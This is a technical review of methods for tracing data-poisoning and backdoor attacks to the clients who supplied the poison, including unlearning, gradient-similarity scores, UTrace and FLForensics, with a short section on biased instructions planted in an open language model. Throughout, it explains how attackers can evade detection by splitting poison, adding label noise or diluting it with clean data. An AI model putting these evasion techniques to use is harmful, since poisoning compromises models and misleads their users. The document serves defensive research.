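In an example with ten classes, a backdoor produces the chosen label with probability 0.99. The loss on the attack input is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it starts at 0.01. Unlearning a sole attacker lowers the probability to 0.10, no better than guessing, and raises the loss to 2.30. With four attackers, unlearning one lowers the probability to 0.77 and raises the loss to 0.26. With ten, the probability is still 0.90 and the loss is 0.10. The loss rises less when there are more attackers, but even with ten, it is ten times as high as before unlearning.

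Exact retraining would leave the loss at 0.01 in both cases with several attackers. If one of four attackers is removed, every remaining sample with the trigger still carries the chosen label, so no sample contradicts the backdoor. If the investigator relabels that attacker's data instead, a quarter of the samples with the trigger contradict the other three quarters. Relabeling is cruder, but it handles redundant attackers better because it adds evidence against the backdoor, while retraining only removes some of the evidence for it.

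The logarithm also helps. When a model is almost certain of the chosen label, its loss is close to zero, and a modest fall in certainty multiplies that loss many times over. Attackers can take away this advantage by making their own labels noisy. Suppose the model gives the chosen label a probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine labels 0.09. The attack still works, because the chosen label is the most likely one, but the loss now starts at 1.66:

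| Attackers | Loss after unlearning one, confident backdoor (starts at 0.01) | Loss after unlearning one, noisy backdoor (starts at 1.66) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.71 |

With four attackers, unlearning one raises the noisy backdoor's loss by only 8%. Ordinary variation between clients could easily hide a change of that size. Rose and colleagues' 2024 experiments are consistent with this analysis. Approximate unlearning flagged all four attackers behind a plain patch backdoor, but with heavy label noise it flagged only 22% of lone attackers and none in groups of four.

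Another weakness, besides noisy labels, is that unlearning an honest client makes the model slightly worse at its ordinary task. Rose and colleagues built a backdoor that turns each class into a different wrong class, so the attack works only if the model first recognises the true class. Unlearning an honest client therefore also weakens the attack, which makes that client look like an attacker. The formula doesn't capture this effect because it leaves *p* unchanged when the investigator unlearns an honest client.

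### Masking in regression

Statisticians encountered the same problem decades ago in outlier detection, where *masking* occurs when one outlier hides the effect of another. If two unusual samples pull a fitted line in the same direction, removing only one hardly moves the line because the other still pulls it, so each looks harmless on its own.

Masking also affects modern checks on whether a study's conclusions depend on a handful of samples. In one trial of microcredit, dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households could produce a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. Nobody can test every possible group of households, so researchers use shortcuts to find the most influential ones. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, showed that several of these shortcuts fail even in simple linear regression.

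A small example separates two reasons for failure. Take 100 ordinary samples, half at *x* = 1, *y* = −1 and half at *x* = −1, *y* = 1, and fit a line through the origin. Its slope is −1. Now add one or two outliers at *x* = 100, *y* = 100. For this kind of regression, the influence function of sample *n* on the slope θ is

*I*ₙ = *x*ₙ · (*y*ₙ − θ*x*ₙ) / (sum of all the *x*²)

The bracket is the residual, or the gap between the sample and the fitted line.

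| Outliers | Slope with all the data | Influence function of one outlier | True change after removing one | True change after removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

With one outlier, the influence function is wrong by a factor of 100. The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual is tiny, and its influence is therefore calculated as if it were a sample that fits well. Removing the outlier and refitting the line gives the right answer. With two outliers, removing one at a time and refitting also fails. Removing either one changes the slope by 0.01, for a total of 0.02, but removing both changes it by 1.99. Huang and colleagues proved more generally that as two such outliers move further out together, the sum of their separate effects shrinks to zero, while their joint effect does not.

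They found the same pattern in less extreme simulated data. They generated 1,000 samples with a downward slope and a cluster of ten outliers that turned the overall slope positive. The ten most influential samples, whether ranked by the influence function or by exact leave-one-out scores, were a mixture of outliers and ordinary samples. Removing those ten did not make the slope negative again. A *greedy* procedure, which repeatedly removed the highest-scoring sample, refitted the line and rescored the rest, found exactly the ten outliers.

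A greedy procedure needs some signal to choose the first sample. With six redundant attackers and a sharp threshold, every client scores zero, so the first removal would be a guess. Huang and colleagues also note that other researchers have deliberately constructed datasets that defeat greedy methods. Their own examples involve natural data and linear regression, not poisoned neural networks, but they show that redundancy can occur without clever attackers or complicated models, and that estimating each sample's separate effect more accurately doesn't solve the problem.

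### Differences between training runs

Even an attacker who isn't fully redundant can escape notice, because two training runs on the same data don't produce the same model. The results depend on factors such as the random starting parameters and the order of the samples. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Existing scoring methods assigned one of those images a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

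They therefore measure influence with a statistical test. If we trained the model many times with a client's data and many times without it, we could record the loss on the harmful output each time. The client is influential if an observer could tell from the loss whether the client had taken part. When both sets of losses follow bell curves of equal width, how easily the observer can tell depends only on μ, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

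Suppose that removing a lone attacker raises the loss by 2 on average, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then μ is 4, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the change 99% of the time. If the attacker has accomplices and its removal raises the loss by only 0.25, μ falls to 0.5 and the test detects the change just 13% of the time. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but slowly:

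| Retraining runs to average | Effective μ | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 16 | 2 | 64% |
| 64 | 4 | 99% |

An influence one-eighth as large takes 64 times as many retraining runs to detect equally well. Noise is a separate problem from redundancy, because enough runs can reveal a small influence but not one that redundancy has reduced to exactly zero.

An average effect also doesn't show how often the effect occurs. Panda and colleagues compare a sample whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with one whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but someone who retrains once would always see the first and usually miss the second. The same could happen when attackers together have only slightly more poison than they need. If removing one attacker makes the backdoor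 fail in one run out of ten, an investigator who retrains once will probably conclude that the client is innocent.

Retraining a model hundreds of times is rarely practical, so Panda and colleagues' method, f-INE, estimates μ from a single training run. It repeatedly measures how closely batches with and without the suspect samples align with the output under investigation. They tested it by adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. More than 60% of the biased instructions appeared in the top fifth of f-INE's ranking, compared with 44% for a method that only averages the alignment. f-INE's scores also varied less between runs.

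f-INE leaves the suspect samples out of the batches it measures but not out of the model's training. It therefore avoids some of the redundancy that defeats retraining, but its score doesn't measure what would happen if someone removed the samples. Panda and colleagues scored individual samples and did not test attacks divided among clients.

### Clients who raise their own scores

Leave-one-out and Shapley scores have uses besides finding attackers. A hospital network, for example, might use them to pay each hospital according to how much its data improve a shared model. A client may then try to raise its own score. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a single client can do this without tampering with the server or seeing anyone else's data.

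Their main measure was a version of the Shapley value for federated learning, which adds up how much each client's updates improve the model's accuracy, round by round, over different groups of clients. They ran ten clients on three image datasets with three types of network, and in most experiments made the lowest-scoring client the dishonest one. That client mixed a small amount of synthetic data into its training, partly to cover classes missing from its real data. Its score rose in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and it moved from last place to between second and seventh. In the best case, its share of the total credit rose from 5% to 17%. Leave-one-out scores also shifted in its favour in the one combination for which they report them.

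The model's accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three. Gao and colleagues' claim that the manipulation left accuracy intact is therefore mostly, but not entirely, right. A standard defence that trims unusual updates caught the dishonest client in at most 2% of rounds.

The experiment is evidence against using contribution scores to decide which clients to trust. A server that excluded its lowest-scoring client would have excluded this one when it behaved honestly and kept it once it began to cheat. However, these scores measure usefulness, not blame for a particular harmful output, and the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could lower its own score in a traceback investigation.

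## Gradient similarity and poison diluted in clean data

An investigator learns little from removing an attacker's data and retraining if the remaining poison still keeps the attack working. The investigator can instead leave everyone's data in place and examine the training. Each time the model learned from a sample, its parameters changed slightly, making the harmful output more or less likely. A sample's score can be the total effect of its updates on that likelihood.

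### From one training step to a score

Suppose training takes one step on a sample *z*, with a step size (or learning rate) η. The step changes the model's parameters θ by subtracting η times the gradient of the loss on *z*:

θ(new) = θ − η · ∇ℓ(*z*)

Let *a* stand for the harmful output, meaning the input together with the wrong answer that the model gave. A low loss on *a* means that the model gives this wrong answer confidently. To a first approximation, the step on *z* lowers the loss on *a* by

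η · ⟨∇ℓ(*z*), ∇ℓ(*a*)⟩

The angle brackets denote the *inner product*, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the products. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, in which case training on *z* also taught the model the harmful output.

A method called *TracIn* adds up this quantity over the steps that used *z*. A common variant, TracInCP, saves the model at a limited number of *checkpoints* during training and scores every sample at every checkpoint:

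TracInCP(*z*, *a*) = sum over checkpoints *t* of η*ₜ* · ⟨∇ℓ(*z*; θ*ₜ*), ∇ℓ(*a*; θ*ₜ*)⟩

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed that this score tends to overlook poison. An inner product grows with the length of both gradients, and a sample's gradient shrinks once the model has learned the sample. With the usual training loss, the part of the gradient that comes from the sample's own label is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that label. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.999, 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.001. Models often learn backdoors quickly and confidently, so poisoned samples may have tiny gradients for most of training.

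Their remedy, *gradient aggregated similarity* (GAS), divides each gradient by its length. That turns the inner product into the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

GAS(*z*, *a*) = sum over checkpoints *t* of η*ₜ* · ⟨∇ℓ(*z*), ∇ℓ(*a*)⟩ / (‖∇ℓ(*z*)‖ · ‖∇ℓ(*a*)‖)

In a model with only two parameters, let the harmful output's gradient be (3, 4), which has length 5:

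| Sample | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, already learned | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Clean, not yet learned | (5, 0) | 15 | 0.6 |

The inner product ranks the clean sample 60 times higher, although the poisoned one points exactly towards the harmful output.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on a deliberately easy task. They trained 30 networks to tell frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". These networks classified every new zero as an airplane. Networks trained without the zeros were split almost evenly on how to classify them, so the 150 zeros had clearly caused this. But none of the four existing methods they tried, including TracInCP and influence functions, consistently placed zeros among the five highest-scoring samples. The versions that divided out gradient length did, and GAS performed best.

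### Copies held by other clients

Neither formula depends on how many copies of a sample the training set contains. If five more clients submit the same poisoned sample, all six copies get the score the original would have alone at the same parameters. Rose and colleagues consider this property crucial for tracing divided attacks. Six redundant attackers could each score as highly as a lone attacker, even though each has a leave-one-out influence of zero.

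The condition "at any given set of parameters" matters because the copies also helped to train the models that the trainer saved. With more copies, the model may learn the backdoor sooner, which shortens the gradients of all the poisoned samples. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this as a group effect, in which related poisoned samples lower each other's losses. Redundancy can therefore still lower TracInCP scores indirectly. GAS removes the effect on gradient length, but extra copies might also change the gradients' directions.

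The original TracIn could also give two attackers with identical files very different scores because one file came up earlier in training. It scores each sample only around the steps that used it, and in the frog and airplane experiment the typical loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through the data. TracInCP and GAS avoid this problem by scoring all samples at the same checkpoints.

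### Averaging over a client's data

These scores are for individual samples, so an investigator who wants to identify clients has to combine them. Adding up each client's scores makes clients with more data look more suspicious. If clean samples score 0.05 and poisoned ones 0.8, an attacker with 625 poisoned samples out of 5,000 has a total of 719, but an honest client with 15,000 clean samples has 750.

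Taking the mean removes the effect of dataset size but introduces *dilution*, in which an attacker's clean samples pull its score towards an honest client's. If a fraction *f* of a client's data is poisoned, its mean score is

0.8 · *f* + 0.05 · (1 − *f*) = 0.05 + 0.75 · *f*

Suppose honest clients' means vary around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the investigator sets the threshold at 0.081 to flag one honest client in a thousand. If attackers' means vary just as much, the results are:

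| Poisoned part of the client's data | Mean score | Standard deviations above the honest average | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.425 | 37.5 | almost 100% |
| 12.5% | 0.144 | 9.4 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.0575 | 0.75 | 1% |

The first two rows match the earlier example of 2,500 poisoned samples, held by one attacker or split among four. Splitting the poison four ways lowers the score by two thirds, but the detector still catches all four attackers because the original signal was so strong. If poisoned samples scored 0.1 instead of 0.8, the same threshold would miss almost all attackers in the four-way split. Recall falls to about half with twelve attackers, each with 4.2% of its data poisoned, and almost to zero with fifty.

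Dilution and redundancy can occur separately. A lone attacker who hides 2,500 poisoned samples among 250,000 also has a mean of 0.0575. Four attackers who each supply only 1,250 samples, half of them poisoned, split the attack without diluting it. An attacker's mean depends on its ratio of poisoned to clean data, and splitting the attack lowers that ratio only if each attacker also contributes plenty of clean data.

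### Scoring only the most suspicious samples

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to work even when only 0.1% of a client's data is poisoned. It calculates a GAS score for each of the client's samples, sorts them, and averages only the *k* highest:

client score = (sum of the client's *k* highest GAS scores) / *k*

With *k* = 32 and the scores above, clients with 50%, 12.5% and 1% poison all score 0.8, because even the client with 1% has 50 poisoned samples. The 2,500 poisoned samples could be split among up to 78 attackers with each still having at least 32.

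Real clean samples don't all score the same, which makes the choice of *k* harder. Suppose every client, honest or not, also has five clean samples that score 0.9 because they happen to resemble the harmful output. The table compares an honest client with an attacker who has 50 poisoned samples, each holding 5,000 samples in total:

| *k* | Honest client | Attacker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
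| 32 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.059 | 0.134 | 0.075 |
| 5,000 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.0075 |

When *k* is too small, the score depends on a few unusual clean samples and may miss the poison altogether. Clean data dilutes the score again when *k* is too large. For an attacker with 625 poisoned samples, *k* = 500 would work well, but the investigator doesn't know how many poisoned samples there are.

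In 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs with ten clients, Rose and colleagues found that values of *k* below 16 weakened UTrace and that 32 worked well for several attacks, but the best value varied widely. When four attackers planted a patch backdoor, recall was nearly 100% at *k* = 32 but below 40% at *k* = 64. When four attackers used a *subpopulation* attack, which mislabels a cluster of similar images, recall was highest at *k* = 256.

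The subpopulation result fits the simple account, because 1,000 poisoned samples divided among four attackers come to about 250 each. The backdoor result is harder to explain this way, because those attackers had about 625 poisoned samples each, far more than a *k* of 64. Rose and colleagues attribute poor results at large *k* to clean samples outweighing poisoned ones. For that to happen at 64, many of the 625 poisoned samples must have scored too low to stand out, perhaps because they aligned poorly with the output under investigation. Counting each attacker's poisoned samples is therefore not enough to choose *k*.

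UTrace has to store gradients so that it can calculate the scores later. Full gradients for every sample would take too much space, so it usually keeps only those of the last one or two layers and compresses them by random projection, which approximately preserves inner products. On CIFAR-10, it stored 64 numbers per sample at each of 50 checkpoints, or 160 million numbers for the 50,000 samples. Because the scores are calculated from these stored numbers, a client can delete its data after training, and an attacker can't substitute a cleaned-up dataset when the investigation begins.

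To save time under secure computation, UTrace first shortlists a client's samples by inner product and calculates cosines only for the shortlist. On film reviews, the shortlist missed the relevant poisoned samples, so Rose and colleagues had to score every sample by cosine. They do not explain the failure, but Hammoudeh and Lowd's account of low-loss poison would predict it.

### Scores from a client's updates

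In ordinary federated learning, the server can't select the top *k* samples, because each update mixes the effects of a client's clean and poisoned data. FLForensics, Jia and colleagues' traceback method, calculates its scores from these updates.

The server saves the shared model and the clients' updates at regular intervals, by default every tenth round. Once someone reports a harmful output, with input *x* and wrong label *y*, client *i* gets the score

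*s*ᵢ = −(sum over saved rounds *t* of α*ₜ* · ⟨∇ℓ(*x*, *y*; *w*ₜ), *g*ᵢ,ₜ⟩)

As before, *w*ₜ is the shared model, *g*ᵢ,ₜ the client's update and α*ₜ* the step size. The formula estimates how much the loss on the harmful output would have fallen if the server had applied only that client's update in each saved round. The minus sign makes the score positive when the client's updates pushed the model towards the harmful output.

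The second score, *s*′ᵢ, protects honest clients with many examples of label *y*. It uses the same formula and label but a different input, which can be an image made of random pixels. These honest clients push the model towards *y* whatever the input, so they should score highly on both inputs, while attackers should score highly only on the harmful one.

A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then groups clients with similar pairs of scores. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. FLForensics first rescales the two scores to a common range, so that neither dominates the distances between clients. A possible outcome with 100 clients is:

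| Cluster | Clients | Average *s* | Average *s*′ | *s*′ / *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Honest, rich in label *y* | 10 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Other honest clients | 70 | −1 | −1 | not used |

FLForensics clears the last cluster because its average *s* is not positive. Across the other 30 clients, *s*′ totals 130 and *s* totals 260, a ratio of 0.5. The method flags each of the remaining clusters whose own ratio is 0.5 or lower, so it flags the attackers and clears the clients rich in label *y*.

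This threshold adapts to the scores, but the pooled ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster must lie above it unless all the ratios are equal. If attackers formed two clusters with ratios of 0.1 and 0.3, and no honest clients had a positive *s*, the method would clear the attackers in the second cluster. FLForensics still found every attacker in the reported experiment with evenly distributed data.

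Jia and colleagues also prove that attackers' first scores are at least as high as those of honest clients whose data is not rich in the label. But their definition of an attack already assumes that each attacker's update leaves the loss on the harmful output no higher than any honest client's update would. The proof does not guarantee a gap between the scores, and a divided attack could make that gap very small.

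### More attackers, or less poison from each

In Jia and colleagues' 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, FLForensics found all the attackers when there were 10 or 20. It missed one out of 30 and two out of 40, and it flagged no honest clients in any of these tests. A version without the second score also found all 20 attackers but wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients.

As the number of attackers rose from 10 to 40, each one's share of the total poison fell from about 10% to 2.5%, but the amount each contributed did not fall. Every attacker copied its own training images, added the trigger to the copies and relabelled them, so about half of its data was poisoned however many others took part. The results are good evidence that a smaller share doesn't hide an attacker who still contributes as much poison, but they don't test whether diluting that poison with clean data would.

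Another of their experiments comes closer. Each of the 20 attackers behaved honestly in some rounds and attacked in others, chosen at random:

| Chance of attacking in each round | Attackers found | Honest clients flagged | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| 80% | 95% | 0% | 61% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.3% | 55% |
| 20% | 65% | 1.3% | 20% |

Honest rounds dilute an attacker's score in the same way that clean samples dilute a mean. When attackers attacked less often, more of them escaped identification, but the backdoor also weakened. Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers must choose between evading FLForensics and making their attack work. That conclusion holds when the number of attackers is fixed, so that attacking less often reduces the total amount of poison. The experiment didn't add attackers to compensate, so it doesn't show whether a larger group could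 keep the total constant while each member attacked less often.

Attackers who followed a fixed schedule had more success with the backdoor but were no harder to detect. When they attacked in every fifth round, the backdoor worked 73% of the time, and FLForensics still found all of them. This result may overstate how well the detector works. If the server saved only the rounds in which they attacked, the attackers' saved updates would contain no honest behaviour to dilute the score.

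### Small updates and mixed updates

An inner-product score is proportional to the length of the update, so an attacker who sends the same update at a quarter of its length gets a quarter of the score. A cosine score doesn't change, because it depends only on direction. To reduce the effect of update size, Jia and colleagues scaled every update to length 1 before scoring it. Since all clients in a round are compared against the same loss gradient, this gives the same ranking within that round as cosine scores would.

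But cosine scores do fall when an attacker mixes its attack with ordinary training. Take an update with an attack part that points directly towards the harmful output and an ordinary part at right angles to it:

| Attack part | Ordinary part | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

In the second row, the attacker only shrinks its update and is still fully detectable from the cosine. In the last row, it sends the same small attack inside a normal-looking update, and both scores are low. Splitting poisoned data among clients who each have plenty of clean data is closer to this last case.

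Jia and colleagues also had attackers multiply their updates by factors from 0.5 to 40. FLForensics found every attacker each time, with no false accusations. This is unsurprising, because the method scales all updates to the same length before scoring them, which cancels the multiplication. The test provides little evidence about how well the method works when attackers use smaller amounts of poison.

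When data is pooled, GAS scales each sample's gradient separately before UTrace combines the scores, so a poisoned sample with a tiny gradient counts as much as a clean one with a large gradient. In federated learning, each client combines the effects of its samples before the server can rescale them, so poisoned samples with small gradients may contribute little to the direction of the update.

### Poison with little influence

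An attacker doesn't necessarily escape detection by choosing poison with low influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with a backdoor that made networks mistake cars for dogs. They gave the attacker a substitute network with the same design, starting parameters and clean training data as the real one. The attacker used it to rank 2,000 candidate samples carrying the trigger and kept the 150 least influential.

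They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision and equals 1 when all the poisoned samples rank first. With randomly chosen poison, GAS scored 0.997. When the poison was the least influential 7.5% of candidates, GAS still scored 0.940 or 0.925, depending on whether the substitute network had learned the backdoor. TracInCP was less reliable, scoring 0.613 with random poison and either 0.772 or 0.356 with the selected samples.

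The selected samples had low influence only relative to other samples carrying the same trigger. Most still aligned better with the harmful output than clean data did, which suggests that low influence alone doesn't make a sample invisible. The experiment doesn't show what happens when dilution lowers a client's average, because Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked individual samples rather than clients.

An investigator can also miss attackers by stopping once the harmful output has gone. Hammoudeh and Lowd's clean-up procedure repeatedly removes the highest-scoring samples and retrains the model until it no longer makes the error under investigation. It removed 98% of the poison in a speech-recognition backdoor but only 65% in a clean-label attack on photographs, although it corrected the error in both cases. If the remaining 35% came from other clients, those clients would go unnoticed even though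 the attack had stopped working.

### Using several harmful outputs

An investigator with several harmful outputs could average each client's scores over all of them. In the dilution example, a client with 1% poison scored 0.75 standard deviations above the honest average. If the noise were independent across outputs, averaging over four outputs would double this gap to 1.5 standard deviations, and averaging over sixteen would raise it to 3. At the same false positive rate, the chance of flagging the client would rise from 1% to 6% with four outputs and 46% with sixteen.

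Some of the noise is probably not independent. Honest clients with many examples of the attackers' chosen label would look suspicious on every such error, so averaging wouldn't clear them. Clearing them would require something like FLForensics' second score.

Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest averaging over outputs when several come from one attack, and Rose and colleagues think that additional errors might help with the hardest cases. Neither group tested this, because both investigated one output at a time. For simple backdoors, one error may be enough. When Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the poison they had traced from a single error, the speech backdoor's success on other inputs fell from 100% to 4.7%. A targeted attack on one image may never produce a second error to investigate.

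### Why clean-label poison is harder to trace

UTrace flagged only 35% of lone attackers who used Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, while approximate unlearning flagged 79%. Dilution can't be the main reason, because each attacker had 500 poisoned samples, far more than the 32 samples that UTrace averaged. The poisoned samples themselves must have scored too low.

A model learns much the same from a slightly altered, correctly labelled photograph of a dog as from a clean one, so the altered photograph's gradient may resemble those of clean samples. If such poison scores 0.3 and an honest client's 32 highest-scoring samples average 0.25, averaging fewer samples or collecting more poison from the same attacker won't create a large gap. Rose and colleagues also point to the small number of poisoned samples and to the attacks' erratic success. A method that depends on the model having learned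 the attack has a weaker signal to detect when the attack only partly succeeds.

Correct labels don't always protect an attacker from detection, though. In a test on malware classifiers, UTrace flagged every lone attacker behind a clean-label backdoor but only 33% of those behind a backdoor with wrong labels. The clean-label attack used features highly important to the classifier, while the wrong-label attack used random ones. Rose and colleagues suggest that the important features made the backdoor more prominent in the gradients. Detection depends on how closely the poison aligns with the harmful output, and correct labels are only one thing that can reduce that alignment.

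Attackers can also try to reduce gradient similarity directly. Hammoudeh and Lowd modified a clean-label attack so that it also tried to minimise an estimate of the GAS score when creating its poison. This gained the attacker little, as the area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. But Rose and colleagues warn that poison might work indirectly, by changing how the model's earlier layers represent an input without aligning with the harmful output. UTrace would be especially vulnerable to this because it usually keeps gradients from only the last one or two layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the layer that dominated a harmful output's gradient varied with the trigger, and for some triggers it was the first layer.

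## Recall, rankings and thresholds as attackers are added

From the arguments so far, we can expect a detector to miss more attackers when they divide their poison, but we can't tell how many more. Rose and colleagues measured this directly in their 2024 tests of UTrace by holding the total amount of poison constant while spreading it over more clients. The servers pool the data, so splitting the poison doesn't weaken the attack, and any fall in recall comes from the detection.

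### One to four attackers among ten clients

The researchers divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs among ten clients, giving each nearly the same mix of classes, and trained a standard image network (ResNet-18). They distributed the poisoned samples at random among one, two, three or four attackers and used the strict threshold described earlier, which should flag only one honest client in a thousand.

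The table gives recall for UTrace and for approximate unlearning. BadNets is the simple patch backdoor with wrong labels.

| Attack and total poison | Method | 1 attacker | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 2,500 samples | UTrace | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| | Unlearning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation, 1,000 | UTrace | 72% | 63% | 47% | 24% |
| | Unlearning | 92% | 55% | 20% | 1.6% |
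| Witches' Brew, 500 | UTrace | 50% | 19% | 1.4% | 0% |
| | Unlearning | 25% | 8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, 500 | UTrace | 35% | 26% | 16% | 0.2% |
| | Unlearning | 79% | 47% | 23% | 9% |

As attackers were added, recall fell in every row except unlearning on BadNets. The type of attack mattered at least as much as the number of attackers, since four BadNets attackers were far easier to find than one attacker using Witches' Brew. BadNets also used the most poison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this difference comes from the attack's design and how much from the amount of poison. The Witches' Brew figures are rough. They are consistent with 24 trials per setting, which would make 1.4% one attacker found out of 72.

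UTrace has a better overall record than unlearning, but unlearning was better at finding a lone subpopulation attacker and fell behind only when there were two or more. Unlearning was also better on Sleeper Agent, however many attackers there were.

The backdoors that Rose and colleagues designed to defeat unlearning also became harder for UTrace to trace, though less so. With noisy labels, UTrace's recall fell from 99% with one attacker to 95% with four. With the backdoor that turns each class into a different wrong class, UTrace's recall fell from 100% to 78%, while unlearning's fell from 79% to 19%.

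### Twenty clients and other kinds of data

Rose and colleagues repeated two of the attacks with the same photographs divided among 20 clients:

| Attackers among 20 | Subpopulation, UTrace | Subpopulation, unlearning | BadNets, UTrace | BadNets, unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 40% | 89% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 8% | 84% | 100% |
| 6 | 79% | 0.8% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 | 60% | 0% | 43% | 100% |

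Recall again falls down each column except the last. Four subpopulation attackers hold about 250 poisoned samples each in both experiments, yet UTrace found 24% of those samples among ten clients and 90% among 20, so recall must depend on more than the amount of poison per attacker. Four attackers may be easier to find when they make up a fifth of the clients than when they make up two fifths. But each client also has only half as much data when there are 20, so the poison is less diluted. For four BadNets attackers, UTrace's recall instead fell from 95% with ten clients to 84% with 20. Rose and colleagues don't explain the contrast.

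Their other experiments used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), film reviews and features of Windows programs. Each cell shows recall with one attacker and then with four:

| Data and attack | UTrace | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, patch backdoor | 91% → 75% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Clothing, flipped labels | 92% → 45% | 58% → 0.7% |
| Clothing, subpopulation | 70% → 27% | 86% → 0.7% |
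| Reviews, inserted characters | 83% → 34% | 3% → 0% |
| Reviews, biblical writing style | 100% → 85% | 86% → 5% |
| Reviews, unusual sentence structure | 100% → 59% | 94% → 0% |
| Reviews, fixed sentence | 100% → 81% | 100% → 0% |
| Malware, random features, wrong labels | 33% → 2% | 3% → 0% |
| Malware, important features, correct labels | 100% → 98% | 100% → 6% |

The drop can be sudden. In the last row, unlearning found 98% of the attackers when there were three, but only 6% when there were four.

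### Good rankings with low recall

In many of these tests, the detector still ranked the attackers highest. On the fixed-sentence backdoor, unlearning had a mean average precision of 1.0 with one, two, three and four attackers, meaning the attackers took the top places in every trial. Its recall over the same trials fell from 100% to 27% and then to zero as attackers were added. For flipped labels on clothing pictures, UTrace's ranking was perfect, but its recall halved. For subpopulation attacks on CIFAR-10, its average precision rose slightly, from 0.982 to 0.988, while its recall fell from 72% to 24%.

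In the perfectly ranked trials, the attackers' scores had dropped below the threshold but were still higher than the honest clients' scores, as in the earlier example with ten clients.

Average precision can also make a ranking look better than it is. With more attackers on the list, even a random order places some of them near the top. For ten clients, the expected average precision of a random order is easy to calculate. The table sets it beside unlearning's results on the class-switching backdoor with noisy labels:

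| Attackers among ten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Unlearning ranks clients hardly better than chance. It seems to improve as attackers are added, but a random ranking also scores higher when there are more attackers. For the same reason, UTrace's steady 0.89 to 0.90 on Sleeper Agent is slightly less impressive with four attackers than with one. This doesn't affect the perfect rankings.

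### How attackers can distort a standardised score

Raw influence scores have no natural unit, so detectors often standardise them. The usual *z-score* is a client's score minus the average across all clients, divided by the standard deviation. Attackers among those clients raise both the average and the standard deviation, which lowers their own z-scores.

Suppose *a* of *n* clients are attackers who all score *h*, and everybody else scores 0. The average is *ah*/*n*, and the standard deviation is *h* · √(*a*(*n* − *a*)) / *n*. Each attacker's z-score is therefore

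*z* = (*h* − *ah*/*n*) / (*h* · √(*a*(*n* − *a*)) / *n*) = √((*n* − *a*)/*a*)

The height *h* cancels out of the z-score, so attackers get the same z-scores whether their raw scores are ten or a thousand times the honest average. Among ten clients, a lone attacker gets a z-score of 3, two attackers get 2 each, three get 1.53 and four get 1.22. If the attackers' scores are unequal, one attacker can stand out more, but this doesn't help the detector much because *a* clients can never all have z-scores above √((*n* − *a*)/*a*).

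Leaving the tested client out of the average and standard deviation doesn't change which clients the detector flags at the same false positive rate. It raises the scores of two attackers from 2 to 2.83 each, but it stretches honest clients' scores in the same way.

This would explain why recall falls while rankings stay intact, because standardising never changes the order of the scores. But it is an inference that UTrace works this way. Rose and colleagues write only that they computed "standardized influence scores" on clean models, and don't specify which average and spread they used. They do describe comparing scores across clients and assume that fewer than half of the clients are attackers, which would suit a scale taken from each run.

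The false positive rates support this inference. Splitting the same poison among more attackers leaves the model and the honest clients' data nearly unchanged, so honest clients' raw scores should hardly change. Yet for BadNets on CIFAR-10, unlearning flagged 2.5% of honest clients with one attacker, then 1.5%, 0.7% and 0.2% as attackers were added. With 20 clients the rate fell from 2.4% to 0.3%, and on clothing pictures from 0.9% to 0.1%. Standardising scores over all clients, including attackers, would produce this pattern, because high-scoring attackers lower everyone else's standardised scores. UTrace's own false positive rates were mostly too close to zero to show a trend.

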